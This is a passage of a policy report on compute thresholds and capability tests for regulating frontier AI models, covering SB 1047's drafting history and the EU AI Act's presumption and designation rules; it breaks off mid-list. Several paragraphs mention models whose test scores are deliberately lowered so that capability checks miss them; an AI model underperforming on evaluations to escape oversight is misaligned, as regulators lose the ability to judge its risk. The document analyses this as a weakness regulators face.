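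Capability can also come from computation after training, called inference compute. A model may get better results if it works longer on each question or produces many answers and picks the best. A developer or user can increase inference compute without changing the trained model. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers straight away might need only 10^24 in one that compensates with more inference compute. These figures are illustrative, not measured. Erben and colleagues leave such techniques out of thresholds aimed at model developers, because they are mostly applied by the companies using a model, but would count them when they form part of training.

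### Large models with low scores

Newer models can overtake older ones that used more compute. Inflection-2 used 1.0 × 10^25 operations, according to its developer. Its successor, Inflection-2.5, beat it on a range of benchmarks. The company said Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, or about 8.4 × 10^24 operations by Epoch's estimate. A threshold of 10^25 would therefore have put the weaker model at the threshold and the stronger one below it.

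Newer models can quickly overtake a leading one. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the leading downloadable model on its cyber index, scored about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. A threshold on relative capability, such as "among the most advanced models", would stop covering a model once enough others overtook it, whereas a compute threshold would keep covering it for as long as the threshold stayed the same.

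A model may also use a lot of compute for a purpose unrelated to the danger. Three of the 33 models on Epoch's list, OpenAI's Sora and two versions of Google's Veo, are video generators. They may raise other concerns, but they are unlikely to do well on a hacking test.

### The missing compute figures

Epoch's list also shows how little outsiders know about training compute. Epoch rates its evidence as high-precision for only 9 of the 33 models, mostly where the developer published the model's size and the amount of data. Another 14 have rough estimates. The remaining 10 are speculative, and for 8 of those, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch gives no figure and judges only that training compute probably exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

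Epoch based several of the rough compute estimates, including those for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on benchmark scores. This method assumes that compute tracks capability, so these estimates cannot be evidence that it does. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) leaves out models such as o1, whose compute would have to be guessed, so its trend excludes many of the top performers.

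The same gap prevents a proper update for 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol had the three highest scores on Epoch's general index in September, and Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead by November. Epoch's list of large models has no compute estimate for any of the five. Epoch's staff acknowledge that they have much less compute data for closed models, especially recent ones. In *Frontier training compute*, Poleg charts the largest estimated training run in Epoch's database up to August 2026 and finds continued exponential growth, but cautions that estimates for undisclosed models may change. The largest runs are therefore probably still growing, but nobody can yet confidently plot capability against compute for the best models of 2026. A regulator with the power to demand compute figures would be much better placed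 to do so.

### How a fixed threshold ages

If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year, that requirement falls tenfold in log 10 ÷ log g years, for example from 10^26 operations to 10^25.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years |
| 4 times | 1.7 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years |
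| 10 times | 1 year |

The right row is hard to choose. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a yearly gain of 5 times (95% confidence interval 2 to 10) when it uses Meta's original LLaMA models to calibrate the effect of compute, and 4 times (1 to 10) when it uses the LLaMA 2 models. A gain of 1 means no improvement, so under the second interval, after a year a threshold could be anywhere from still accurate to ten times too high. A second measure in the paper, of the quality of the training methods, gives 8 times (6 to 10) and 4 times (3 to 6), respectively.

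The uncertainty has two main sources. The first is how much extra compute raises capability. The smaller this effect is assumed to be, the more of the observed progress must come from efficiency. The second is the assumption that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs, when it may improve faster at 10^25 than at 10^21. Testing this directly would require repeating very large training runs with older and newer methods, which Erben and colleagues consider prohibitively expensive. They also point out that breakthroughs tend to arrive suddenly, so even a correct yearly average could be a poor guide to the next twelve months.

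The compute needed for a given capability is falling, but the compute developers use rose four to five times a year between 2018 and 2024. A fixed threshold therefore catches more models each year, while the models below it become more capable. Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on its aim. Suppose it starts at 10^26, the largest training runs grow 4.5-fold a year and efficiency improves fourfold a year. After two years, a threshold meant to follow the frontier should be about 2 × 10^27, more than 300 times the roughly 6 × 10^24 needed to follow a fixed level of capability.

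Lowering the threshold would also catch older models, even though a model trained with 10^25 operations some years ago is far less capable than one trained with 10^25 today. Erben and colleagues mention excluding older models by their date of development, but they would rather use other legal tools to deal with capable small models. They also note that society may learn to defend itself against a capability, which would be a reason to leave the threshold alone or raise it.

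### How many models pass each threshold

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed different compute thresholds by the end of each year to 2028. They start with all the compute used for AI and assume that it grows about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of a detailed forecast (3.4-fold) and the historical rate (6.3-fold). They assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They assume that the largest training run of each year gets between 5% and 50% of that year's training compute. They then divide models into size classes, each covering a factor of ten, and give each class roughly ten times as much compute in total as the class below, matching the pattern from 2017 to 2023. Finally, they fill each class with randomly drawn models until its compute runs out, and repeat the whole process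 1,000 times.

| Threshold | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 45 (32 to 64) | 77 (51 to 119) | 165 (103 to 306) |
| 10^26 | 7 (3 to 11) | 24 (12 to 38) | 81 (45 to 148) |

The first figure in each cell is the median, and the brackets give the range expected to contain the true number with 90% probability. When Kumar and Manning ran the method on 2020 to 2023, every actual count fell within the predicted range. This supports the method less than it seems to, because they took their assumptions from data that included those years. For 2024, which they did not use to fit the trends, the median prediction was 23 models above 10^25 and Epoch had found 24, although they had set the size of that year's largest model by hand.

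Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches a similar result starting from investment in the largest training run, the price of hardware and the number of models released. It projects around 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both forecasts extrapolate from Epoch's database. The JRC study, which also used Epoch's data, shows how wide the uncertainty can be. Its projections for 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 run from 25 to 2,007 models.

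The latest public count, Epoch's list, cannot be used to test the forecasts for the end of 2026, because in November 2026 it still contained no model released after mid-2025. It has 33 models above 10^25 and mentions 22 more that Epoch believes are below that level but cannot rule out. As a count for mid-2025, 33 fits the forecast of 32 to 64 for the end of that year. Only two models have estimates above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Any of the eight models without an estimate might also exceed 10^26.

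These numbers are also not counts of regulated models. Some models never reach the market of the country whose law applies, and Epoch counts several versions built on the same training run as one, whereas a law might count them separately. The numbers still give an idea of the testing workload. If Kumar and Manning's medians are right, a "both" rule at 10^26 would have required capability tests of about 24 models by the end of 2026 and 81 by the end of 2028. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far would keep the number fairly steady, at 14 to 16 new models a year in their median forecast. But that threshold would rise with the largest run, so a model of a given size would eventually fall below it, even if it were as dangerous as before.

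### Disagreement as a warning sign

Erben and colleagues propose using disagreements between compute and capability mainly to catch developers who understate their compute to stay below a threshold. A regulator would compare each model's benchmark results with the compute its developer declared, and investigate any model that performs unusually well for that amount. The regulator could also use the comparison to check models that are supposedly far below the threshold and to find large training runs that nobody declared.

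Epoch, for example, assumed that Inflection-2.5 had used at least as much compute as Inflection-2 because it performed better, and put it on the list even though the developer's statement implied slightly less. But Inflection might have found a more efficient way to train. Regulators cannot distinguish a false declaration from a real improvement in efficiency by scores alone, so the scores can justify an investigation but not a finding that the developer broke the law.

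The check is also too coarse to catch small understatements. Epoch's inferred figures were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and 90% of the errors were between factors of 1.1 and 5.0. If a developer used 1.5 × 10^25 operations and declared 9 × 10^24, the discrepancy would be well within the normal error. A regulator that investigated every threefold discrepancy would also have opened cases on DeepSeek-v2 and the middle-sized Llama 3 model, which both look too good for their known compute. The method is better suited to catching a developer that declares a tenth or a twentieth of what it used.

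The method also needs recent comparison data. If efficiency improves fourfold each year, a curve based on last year's models will make a new model appear to have used four times its declared compute, even if the declared figure is accurate. Epoch therefore did not infer a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro. It also does not apply the method to reasoning models, because their heavy use of inference compute may change the relationship between training compute and scores. A regulator could draw a separate curve for reasoning models, but only if enough developers declared their compute truthfully. If most of them understated it, the curve would shift and the understated figures would look normal.

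For a compute trigger, an investigation would be worthwhile under either explanation. If the developer understated its compute, the model belongs above the threshold, and if the developer was honest, the regulator has found a capable model that the trigger misses. Epoch built its list by searching public benchmarks and leaderboards for models that scored at least as well as the weaker models known to exceed 10^25. A regulator could do the same at little cost and save the specialised tests for the models that stand out, instead of testing everything below the threshold. It could also look for very large models with surprisingly poor results, since such a model may be a failed training run, or its developer may have lowered the scores on purpose.

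### Which mistakes the two tests share

Efficient training and distillation can keep a dangerous model below a compute threshold, but they don't lower its score on a capability test. A distilled model scores well on a hacking test however little compute it took to train. Poor testing and deliberately lowered scores can make a capability test miss a dangerous model, but they don't change the number of operations used to train it. If one trigger misses a dangerous model for one of these reasons, the other will probably catch it, so here it is reasonable, or even pessimistic, to assume independence in the error formulas.

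Both tests can miss a capability that appears only with more inference compute, because training compute excludes inference and a capability test run on a small budget will not reveal it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting a model's score at a range of inference budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the test has measured only part of what the model can do. Both tests can also miss abilities that a model gains from fine-tuning after release or from added software tools, because the operation count and test result were recorded earlier. They can miss a narrow biological model too, if the capability test covers only general skills. Testing at higher budgets, with tools attached and in the relevant specialist fields would reduce these misses, at some expense, whereas moving the compute threshold would do little about most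 of them.

The two triggers overlap less on models that don't need regulating, provided that the capability test measures a specific danger. A video generator or a language model that newer ones have surpassed may exceed the compute threshold, but it should do badly on a demanding test of hacking or biology. If the capability trigger is a general benchmark, the overlap is probably much larger. In one analysis in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, three underlying factors account for about 95% of the variation in models' results across several benchmarks. General scores of this kind rise with compute, so a large, broadly skilled model with no unusual ability to cause harm would exceed both thresholds. A rule that requires both triggers would then exempt few of the models that the compute threshold had wrongly caught.

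## What happened when drafters let either test suffice?

California's SB 1047 had an "either" trigger from February to June 2024. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill to make developers of the most advanced models guard against catastrophes, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks. It originally covered a model if it was trained with enough compute or was likely to perform as well as one trained with that much. In June, an amendment removed the performance test and added a minimum training cost. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the final version in September, so no developer or court ever had to apply the original definition or the amended one. The bill's history shows how hard an "either" trigger is to draft and defend, but not how one would work in practice.

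### The clause and its replacement

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as amended on 8 April, covered any model that met either a compute test or a performance test. A model met the compute test if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations. It met the performance test if it was trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The Act measured performance by benchmarks "commonly used to quantify the general performance of state-of-the-art foundation models" (broadly trained models that can serve many purposes).

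The previous version also had the words "in 2024" in the compute limb, which, read literally, would have limited the threshold to models trained that year. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, explains in a footnote that the drafters had left the words there by mistake. The April version kept them only in the performance limb, where they fixed the standard at the 2024 level no matter how much later models improved.

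The 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) has no performance test. It covers a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and that much compute would cost over $100 million at average cloud prices, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". Later amendments added models made by heavily fine-tuning a covered model. The final text also required a state agency to update the definition by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The agency could change the compute thresholds but not the $100 million, which would rise only with inflation, as the legal blog Inside Global Tech notes.

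*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, also published by the Institute for Law & AI, analyses both definitions. The early version included a performance test that widened the definition, so that capable models could qualify even if they used too little compute to reach the threshold. In the final version, a model had to pass both the compute and cost tests, which narrowed the definition to avoid catching large models that had become cheap to train.

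### What the early clause left open

The clause named no benchmark or score. The California Senate Judiciary Committee found that it "suffers from a lack of clarity" and asked who would determine which benchmarks were in common use. *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, a commentary, mentions others who found the clause too vague for the same reason. A model might equal the 2024 standard in mathematics but not in programming, and the clause did not specify how many benchmarks it had to match. A separate exemption in the bill was more precise because it required a model to perform worse than a comparison model on all the relevant benchmarks. The clause also covered only general performance, so a specialised biological model could have a dangerous skill and still meet neither test.

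There may have been no model to serve as the standard. According to Wiener's statement in the committee analysis, the largest models trained by then had used only about 10^25 operations. On Epoch AI's list, the first models with estimates above 10^26 came out in 2025. A court might therefore have had to decide how well a hypothetical model would have performed. Even a real model would not have settled the standard, because developers differ in skill. Inflection-2.5 beat Inflection-2 with less compute, and a good and a mediocre model trained with 10^26 operations could likewise have set quite different standards.

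The clause also did not specify whose expectation counted. The developer would have had to judge first, and California's Attorney General, who was to enforce the bill, could have disagreed in court. The clause's reference to a "sufficiently large" quantity of compute was also unclear. It could mean the amount that developers using ordinary methods needed in a given year to match the 2024 standard, in which case an unusually efficient model trained with less would not be covered. Or it could mean the amount that the particular model needed, given its data and training methods, which would cover a small model distilled from a strong teacher.

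The uncertainty would have grown each year as training methods improved. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a yearly gain of two to ten times, so the number of operations equivalent to 10^26 in 2024 could have been anywhere from 10^24 to 2.5 × 10^25 by 2026. A developer planning a run of 10^25 operations that year would have been covered at the low end of this range but not at the high end.

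The clause also created a timing problem, because some of the bill's duties, such as protecting the model against theft, began before training, when no benchmark scores existed. The clause did not make clear whether a model that did better than anyone had reasonably expected became covered at that point. If it became covered then, its developer would already have trained it without the required protection.

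### Why the performance limb went

Industry groups attacked the definition from the start. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce, quoted in the Judiciary Committee's analysis, complained of "little to no certainty" about what the definition meant in practice. The coalition also argued that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year, and that a small or weaker model could be more dangerous than a large, strong one. The committee shared the complaint about clarity, and Wiener promised to make it easier to determine which models the bill would cover in future. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a broadly favourable review, also suggests simplifying the criteria for covered models.

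When the amendments came in June, Wiener gave a different reason for narrowing the bill. In a statement quoted in MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, he said that the bill focused on "well-resourced developers" of the largest models and left startups free to innovate. Inside Global Tech also interprets the cost threshold as a way to exclude small companies' models. Supporters used the new figure to reassure startups. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page on their website, says that the vast majority of startups would have "little or no new duties".

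In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi, a blogger who supported the bill, calls the change "The Big Flip". He thinks industry lobbyists and exaggerated claims made Wiener feel bullied into it. This is his interpretation of Wiener's motives, but the Institute for Law & AI also reports that the Assembly repeatedly amended the bill after complaints that it would stifle innovation.

The drafters therefore probably replaced the performance test both because it was vague and because they were concerned about smaller developers, though the available documents do not establish which reason mattered more. Concern for smaller developers better explains why they replaced the test with a minimum cost of $100 million. Deleting the test would have been enough to fix the vagueness, and the minimum is useful mainly for reassuring companies that spend less.

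The amendment removed the performance test, which made two of the coalition's other complaints harder to answer. The drafters had included the test to address the worry that a compute threshold would go out of date, and it was the only part of the definition that could cover a capable model trained with less compute. Without it, the bill depended on someone updating the threshold.

### Two models under each version

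Kestrel and Osprey, the invented models from the first section, show what the amendments changed. Kestrel is small and efficient, and was trained with 3 × 10^25 operations. Suppose it also matches the 2024 standard on general benchmarks. Osprey was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and performs poorly. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, Kestrel's training cost about $21 million and Osprey's about $140 million. The last row is for a model like Osprey that another developer trains after the price of compute has halved.

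| Model | April version | 5 June version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestrel, $21 million | Covered, if the expectation was reasonable | Not covered | Not covered |
| Osprey, $140 million | Covered, exemption possible | Covered, exemption possible | Covered, no exemption |
| A later Osprey, $70 million | Covered, exemption possible | Not covered | Not covered |

The exemption let the developer of a harmless large model avoid most duties. Under the April version, Osprey's developer could certify before training that the model would be no more capable than one that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities. This would have been hard, because few companies spend $140 million on a model they expect to be weak. If the model turned out weak anyway, the developer could run capability tests after training and certify it then. The early bill paired an "either" trigger with something like a rebuttable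 presumption, except that the developer rather than an authority made the decision.

*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, proposed abolishing the exemption. The committee found it confusing to ask for an assessment of a model that did not exist yet, and saw little sense in exempting some models from a bill that assumed all models above a certain size were risky. The final bill dropped both the capability test that had extended its coverage to small models and the one that had exempted large models.

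The same committee wanted the agency to be able to update the compute threshold, because it thought a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day cause the kind of harm the bill was meant to prevent. But lowering the threshold would not have solved this problem. At $70 million for 10^26 operations, the cost test already excluded every model trained with less than about 1.4 × 10^26. Even with a compute threshold of 10^25, Kestrel would have fallen about $79 million short of the cost threshold. And as compute gets cheaper, $100 million buys more of it, as a legal note on Mondaq points out, so the cost test would have excluded larger and larger models. The committee acknowledged that changing the cost threshold might require new legislation. In practice, the agency could have narrowed the definition for newly trained models but hardly widened it.

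(The Institute for Law & AI puts the cost of 10^26 operations above $100 million at the time, so on its estimate the cost test excluded nothing at first. The problem would then have appeared only as prices fell, or as soon as the agency tried to lower the compute threshold.)

The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) reports that Newsom raised concerns about which models the bill covered when he vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He then convened a working group to develop a policy framework for frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in 2025 with a compute threshold of 10^26 and no performance criterion.

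### What belongs in the statute and what an agency should decide

A statute that sets an "either" trigger can define the capability test in general terms and let an agency issue a more detailed definition. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a statute takes more effort to pass than a regulation, but it has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court. An agency usually has more technical expertise and can revise a regulation more easily.

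Compute thresholds can go in either a statute or a regulation. For capability, the Institute's paper suggests that a general description of the required level suits a statute, whereas specific tests and scores may suit a regulation better, especially if they need frequent updates. The early SB 1047 had the general description but didn't assign anyone to choose the tests and scores. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary lists several tasks for the proposed Frontier Model Division, such as issuing safety guidance and setting up a system for accrediting outside certifiers, but not choosing the benchmarks for the definition. By late June the bill gave a regulator power to update the definition, but the definition no longer had a performance criterion.

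Explicit authority has mattered more in US federal law since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Federal courts used to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, a doctrine known as Chevron deference. Now they interpret the statute themselves. The Institute gives the example of the term "small electric motor", which the Department of Energy defined in 2010 to include motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything from 1 to 3 horsepower was too powerful to count as small. The court deferred to the department in 2011, but the department would probably find it harder to win today.

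The Institute applies this to a hypothetical federal law with SB 1047's early definition. Unless the law expressly authorised an agency to determine how much compute counted as equivalent in a given year, developers could challenge any figure the agency published. Even with that authority, the agency might not be able to use a different measure if compute stopped being informative. Congress could grant broader powers, but unelected officials would then have wide discretion over whom to regulate, and a court might find that Congress had delegated too much. These are federal doctrines, and a California agency would have operated under state law.

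In the 1990s and early 2000s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by how many operations it could theoretically perform per second. Ordinary computers improved so fast that the Clinton administration had to revise the threshold repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. SB 1047's final version would have left California in a similar position, because its agency could have changed the thresholds but not the measure.

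A federal agency generally has to publish a proposed regulation, consider comments and issue a final rule, which can take several months to several years. If the compute needed for a given capability falls fourfold a year, a threshold based on data from the start of an 18-month process will be eight times too high by the end. Congress can shorten the process by setting deadlines or waiving some steps.

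The Institute also discusses a definition based on what regulators do not yet understand. US chemicals law similarly has separate rules for "new" substances, which are those not on an official list. A model would stop being covered once regulators were familiar with its capabilities and risks, so the definition would keep up with the frontier without new legislation. But someone would still have to decide when a model was familiar enough, or lawmakers would need a proxy such as compute.

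### Is an "either" trigger worth the trouble?

The main argument for an "either" trigger is that it covers efficient models without a new law. Under a compute threshold of 10^26 operations alone, a developer who matches the 2024 standard with far less compute has no duties until legislators act, which can take a long time. In California, Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, but the state had no law of this kind until SB 53 in 2025.

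Opponents can reply that a standard fixed at the 2024 level covers more models every year, including many that are no longer unusually dangerous. The Assembly committee made a similar point about compute, noting that testing models of 10^26 operations might make no sense once far larger ones existed. Supporters could accept this and let an agency raise the standard as society learns to defend itself. The disagreement would then be about what the law should assume until the agency acts. An "either" trigger keeps covering models that meet the 2024 standard, whereas a compute threshold leaves out those trained with less compute.

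The most serious objection is that developers below the compute threshold have to test their models to find out whether the law applies to them. In the earlier example with 200 models, this meant 166 capability tests. Under the March version of SB 1047, a developer that guessed wrong could face a penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation, which for Kestrel would be at least $2.1 million. The Chamber of Commerce also complained that the exemption required developers to assess a model before training it, when they could only test it afterwards. The performance limb had the same problem.

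Cheap screening would address much of this. SB 1047's performance test used general benchmarks, which cost far less than expert red-teaming for biological or cyber risks. The agency could also publish a compute level each year below which no model had to be screened, so most developers would know before training that they were exempt. Only models between that level and the main threshold would have to be run on the benchmarks, and only those with high scores would need specialised tests. The law could excuse developers who reasonably predicted a lower score before training, provided that their duties began once the actual scores were known. The April version of SB 1047 already excused good-faith errors about the safety exemption if the developer reported them within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model.

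Screening would still miss narrow but dangerous models and models with deliberately lowered scores, and it would come too late to protect a surprisingly capable model during training. A regulator could catch some of these models by checking public results itself and designating individual models, as the European Commission can under the EU AI Act. This would move much of the cost from developers to the regulator, which would need staff who could run and interpret the tests. It would also have been controversial in California, where the state's Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) objected to the proposed Frontier Model Division partly because its new tests and benchmarks might conflict with federal rules.

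## How does the EU AI Act join the two tests?

Under the EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, the European Commission can apply the rules for models above the compute threshold to a model below it, and can exempt a model above it from those rules. The early version of SB 1047 gave no public authority this power over individual models.

The Act sorts models in two stages. It first identifies general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The provider, the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market, must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act then identifies a smaller class of these models, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Their providers must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and guard it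 against theft. They can follow a code of practice to show that they comply.

### Which models count as general-purpose

The Act defines a general-purpose model by capability, as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) conclude that listing those tasks is not feasible, and offer a simpler indicator. A model meets it if training took more than 10^23 operations and the model can either generate language (as text or speech) or generate images or video from text.

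The 10^23 figure comes from a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the start of the Act) under which models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data count as general. Training a model of that size typically takes about 10^23 operations. The Commission chose language because, in its view, no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities.

On its own, the indicator is a "both" rule that uses the kind of output in place of a capability test. But the guidelines' examples show that the indicator is not conclusive.

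| Model | Above 10^23? | Listed output? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on broad text, 10^24 | Yes | Yes | Likely |
| Trained on text, 10^22, few skills | No | Yes | No |
| Speech transcription only, 10^24 | Yes | Yes | No, too narrow |
| Chess only, 10^24 | Yes | No | No |

The transcription model meets both conditions but still falls outside the class because it does only one thing. Conversely, a model that does not meet both conditions counts as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. Compute and output type therefore give a default answer to a question about capability, and a provider or the Commission can depart from that default. The Commission mentions in a footnote that it may use benchmarks to answer that question in future.

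### Two routes into the systemic-risk class

Article 51 of the Act (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*) has the form of an "either" trigger. It classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if the model has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations.

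Under the Act, compute is therefore evidence that a model meets the capability condition, and a provider can contest that evidence. SB 1047 instead made compute a separate condition.

The Act's capability standard also changes over time, unlike SB 1047's, which was fixed. The European Commission expects the bar for "most advanced" to change as capabilities increase and risks evolve. A model that would have been among the best in 2024 may therefore not qualify if a provider releases it in 2026, even though it may be just as dangerous.

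Legally, a model with high-impact capabilities belongs to the class even if it was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, and its provider has the duties from the moment it qualifies. But the European Commission has not specified which benchmarks would show that a model has such capabilities. It also interprets the duty to notify as applying only to models that exceed the compute threshold and to heavily modified versions of models that already have high-impact capabilities. Under that interpretation, the provider of a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations that matched the leading models would have the other duties of the class but would not have to notify the Commission. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes only two ways into the class, a "compute threshold condition" and a "designation condition", which is probably a fair summary of how the Act will work in practice.

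### Notification

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Providers plan and allocate compute in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main pre-training run begins. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and describes how the provider calculated it.

A provider whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep adding up the training compute it uses, because the guidelines treat everything the provider later does to the model, before or after release, as part of the same model. A provider that used 9 × 10^24 operations for pre-training and another 2 × 10^24 for later training would cross the 10^25 threshold, perhaps when the model was already on sale. According to the European Commission, another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if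 it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

The other duties can start later than the notification, because the FAQ dates them from when the model meets the compute threshold. Suppose a developer plans a run of 5 × 10^25 operations in January and trains at an even pace from March to July. The developer must notify the Commission in January, but the model passes 10^25 about a month into training, so the duty to guard it against theft would start around the beginning of April. Under the "both" rule considered earlier, that duty would not start until test results arrived in August.

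### Rebuttal

Article 52 gives a provider two ways to argue, with its notification, that its model exceptionally does not belong in the class.

The more obvious argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, and the provider must supply the evidence. The European Commission asks for actual or forecast benchmark results and strongly advises adding other details that affect capability, such as the number of parameters, the training methods and the tools the model will use. It then considers whether the arguments are substantiated enough to be "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. A provider with mixed evidence would probably fail to meet this demanding standard.

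Alternatively, the provider can accept that the model has the capabilities but argue that its specific characteristics keep it from posing systemic risk. The provider cannot base this argument on safeguards. In the Commission's view, a model that is safe only because of its safeguards still poses the risk, and the provider has to keep managing it. If safeguards were enough to take a model out of the class, a provider that put them in place would no longer have a duty to maintain them.

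In its review, the Commission also considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a provider whose model used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP has a better case than one whose model used 2 × 10^26. Video generators such as Sora and Veo are also plausible candidates for a rebuttal, because they meet the Act's criteria at both stages, by output type and by compute, but lack a language model's range of skills.

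A provider that notifies before training has no finished model to test and must rely on forecasts, which Heim and Koessler judged highly unreliable. Neither side can establish what the model will be able to do, so the burden of proof may decide many early cases.

The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers a provider's rebuttal. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it sends the provider a draft decision and gives it a chance to respond and to see the file. A final rejection confirms that the duties have applied since the model met the condition. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if the original information turns out to be seriously incomplete or wrong, and the Commission can then reverse its decision. The guidelines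 describe this procedure without giving the Commission a deadline, so the duties might last for much of a model's commercial life even if the provider eventually wins.

### Designation and reassessment

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises on enforcement. It must consider the criteria in an annex to the Act. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists criteria including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the training compute and the kinds of input and output. In a question-and-answer document, the Commission also mentions capability evaluations, the number of users, scalability and access to tools.

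Designation is therefore broader than a capability test. A moderately capable model with very many users might qualify because of its impact. Recital 111, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for an overall assessment of the criteria, so providers have no formula for predicting the outcome.

The Commission can also designate a model if its provider failed to give the required notification. The duties then apply retroactively from the moment the model met the capability condition, and the provider may face a fine. For an ordinary designation, the duties begin when the provider learns of the decision.

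The provider of a model that the Commission designated under the annex can ask for a reassessment after six months. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider can ask again after another six months. The guidelines describe no similar request for a model that entered the class through the compute presumption. The provider of such a model argues against the classification when it submits its notification. If newer models overtake the model two years later, the guidelines offer no obvious way to remove it from the class, even though the capability standard has risen.

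### The structure as a formula

Let G mean that a model is general-purpose, H that it has high-impact capabilities, and D that a designation is in force. Leaving aside the rarer argument that a highly capable model poses no systemic risk, the legal rule is:

covered = G and (H or D)

Nobody can observe H directly. In practice the Act relies on C, training compute above 10^25, and R, a rebuttal that the Commission has accepted:

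covered in practice = G and ((C and not R) or D)

Now suppose that a perfect capability test decides every rebuttal, and that every provider with a good case makes it. The Commission then accepts a rebuttal exactly when the model lacks high-impact capabilities, so "not R" is the same as H. Above the threshold, a model stays covered only if it has those capabilities. Below the threshold there is no presumption to rebut, but Article 51 covers a model with high-impact capabilities anyway. For general-purpose models without a designation, the two cases add up to:

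(C and H) or (not C and H) = H

A compute threshold of 10^24 floating-point operations would cover the same models as one of 10^27. The threshold would still determine who has to act first, who has to produce evidence and when the duties start.

| | Above 10^25 | Below 10^25, designated |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts first | The provider, by notifying | The Commission, alone or after an alert |
| Who makes the case | The provider, for leaving the class | The Commission, for including the model |
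| When duties begin | When the model meets the condition | When the provider learns of the decision |
| How the model can leave | Arguments with the notification | Reassessment after six months |

Capability tests are imperfect, so the position of the compute threshold affects which models are included in the class. Suppose two models have the same ambiguous test results, but one was trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations and the other with 0.9 × 10^25. The first stays in the class because its provider cannot clearly disprove the presumption, while the second stays out because the Commission cannot clearly justify a designation. Most errors above the threshold should therefore be models included needlessly, and most errors below it should be models missed.

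The calculation also assumes that someone identifies the capable models below the threshold. In the example with 200 models, perfect rebuttals would release every harmless model above the threshold. But if nobody checked the models below it, the Act would not cover the 4 models of concern there and would work as a "both" rule. To cover those 4, the Commission would have to find and designate them, which requires a way of measuring high-impact capabilities.

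### A proposed score for high-impact capabilities

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) published *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), which would combine several benchmarks into one score and compare it with the score of a chosen reference model. This outside study does not represent the Commission's position.

It suggests six benchmarks:

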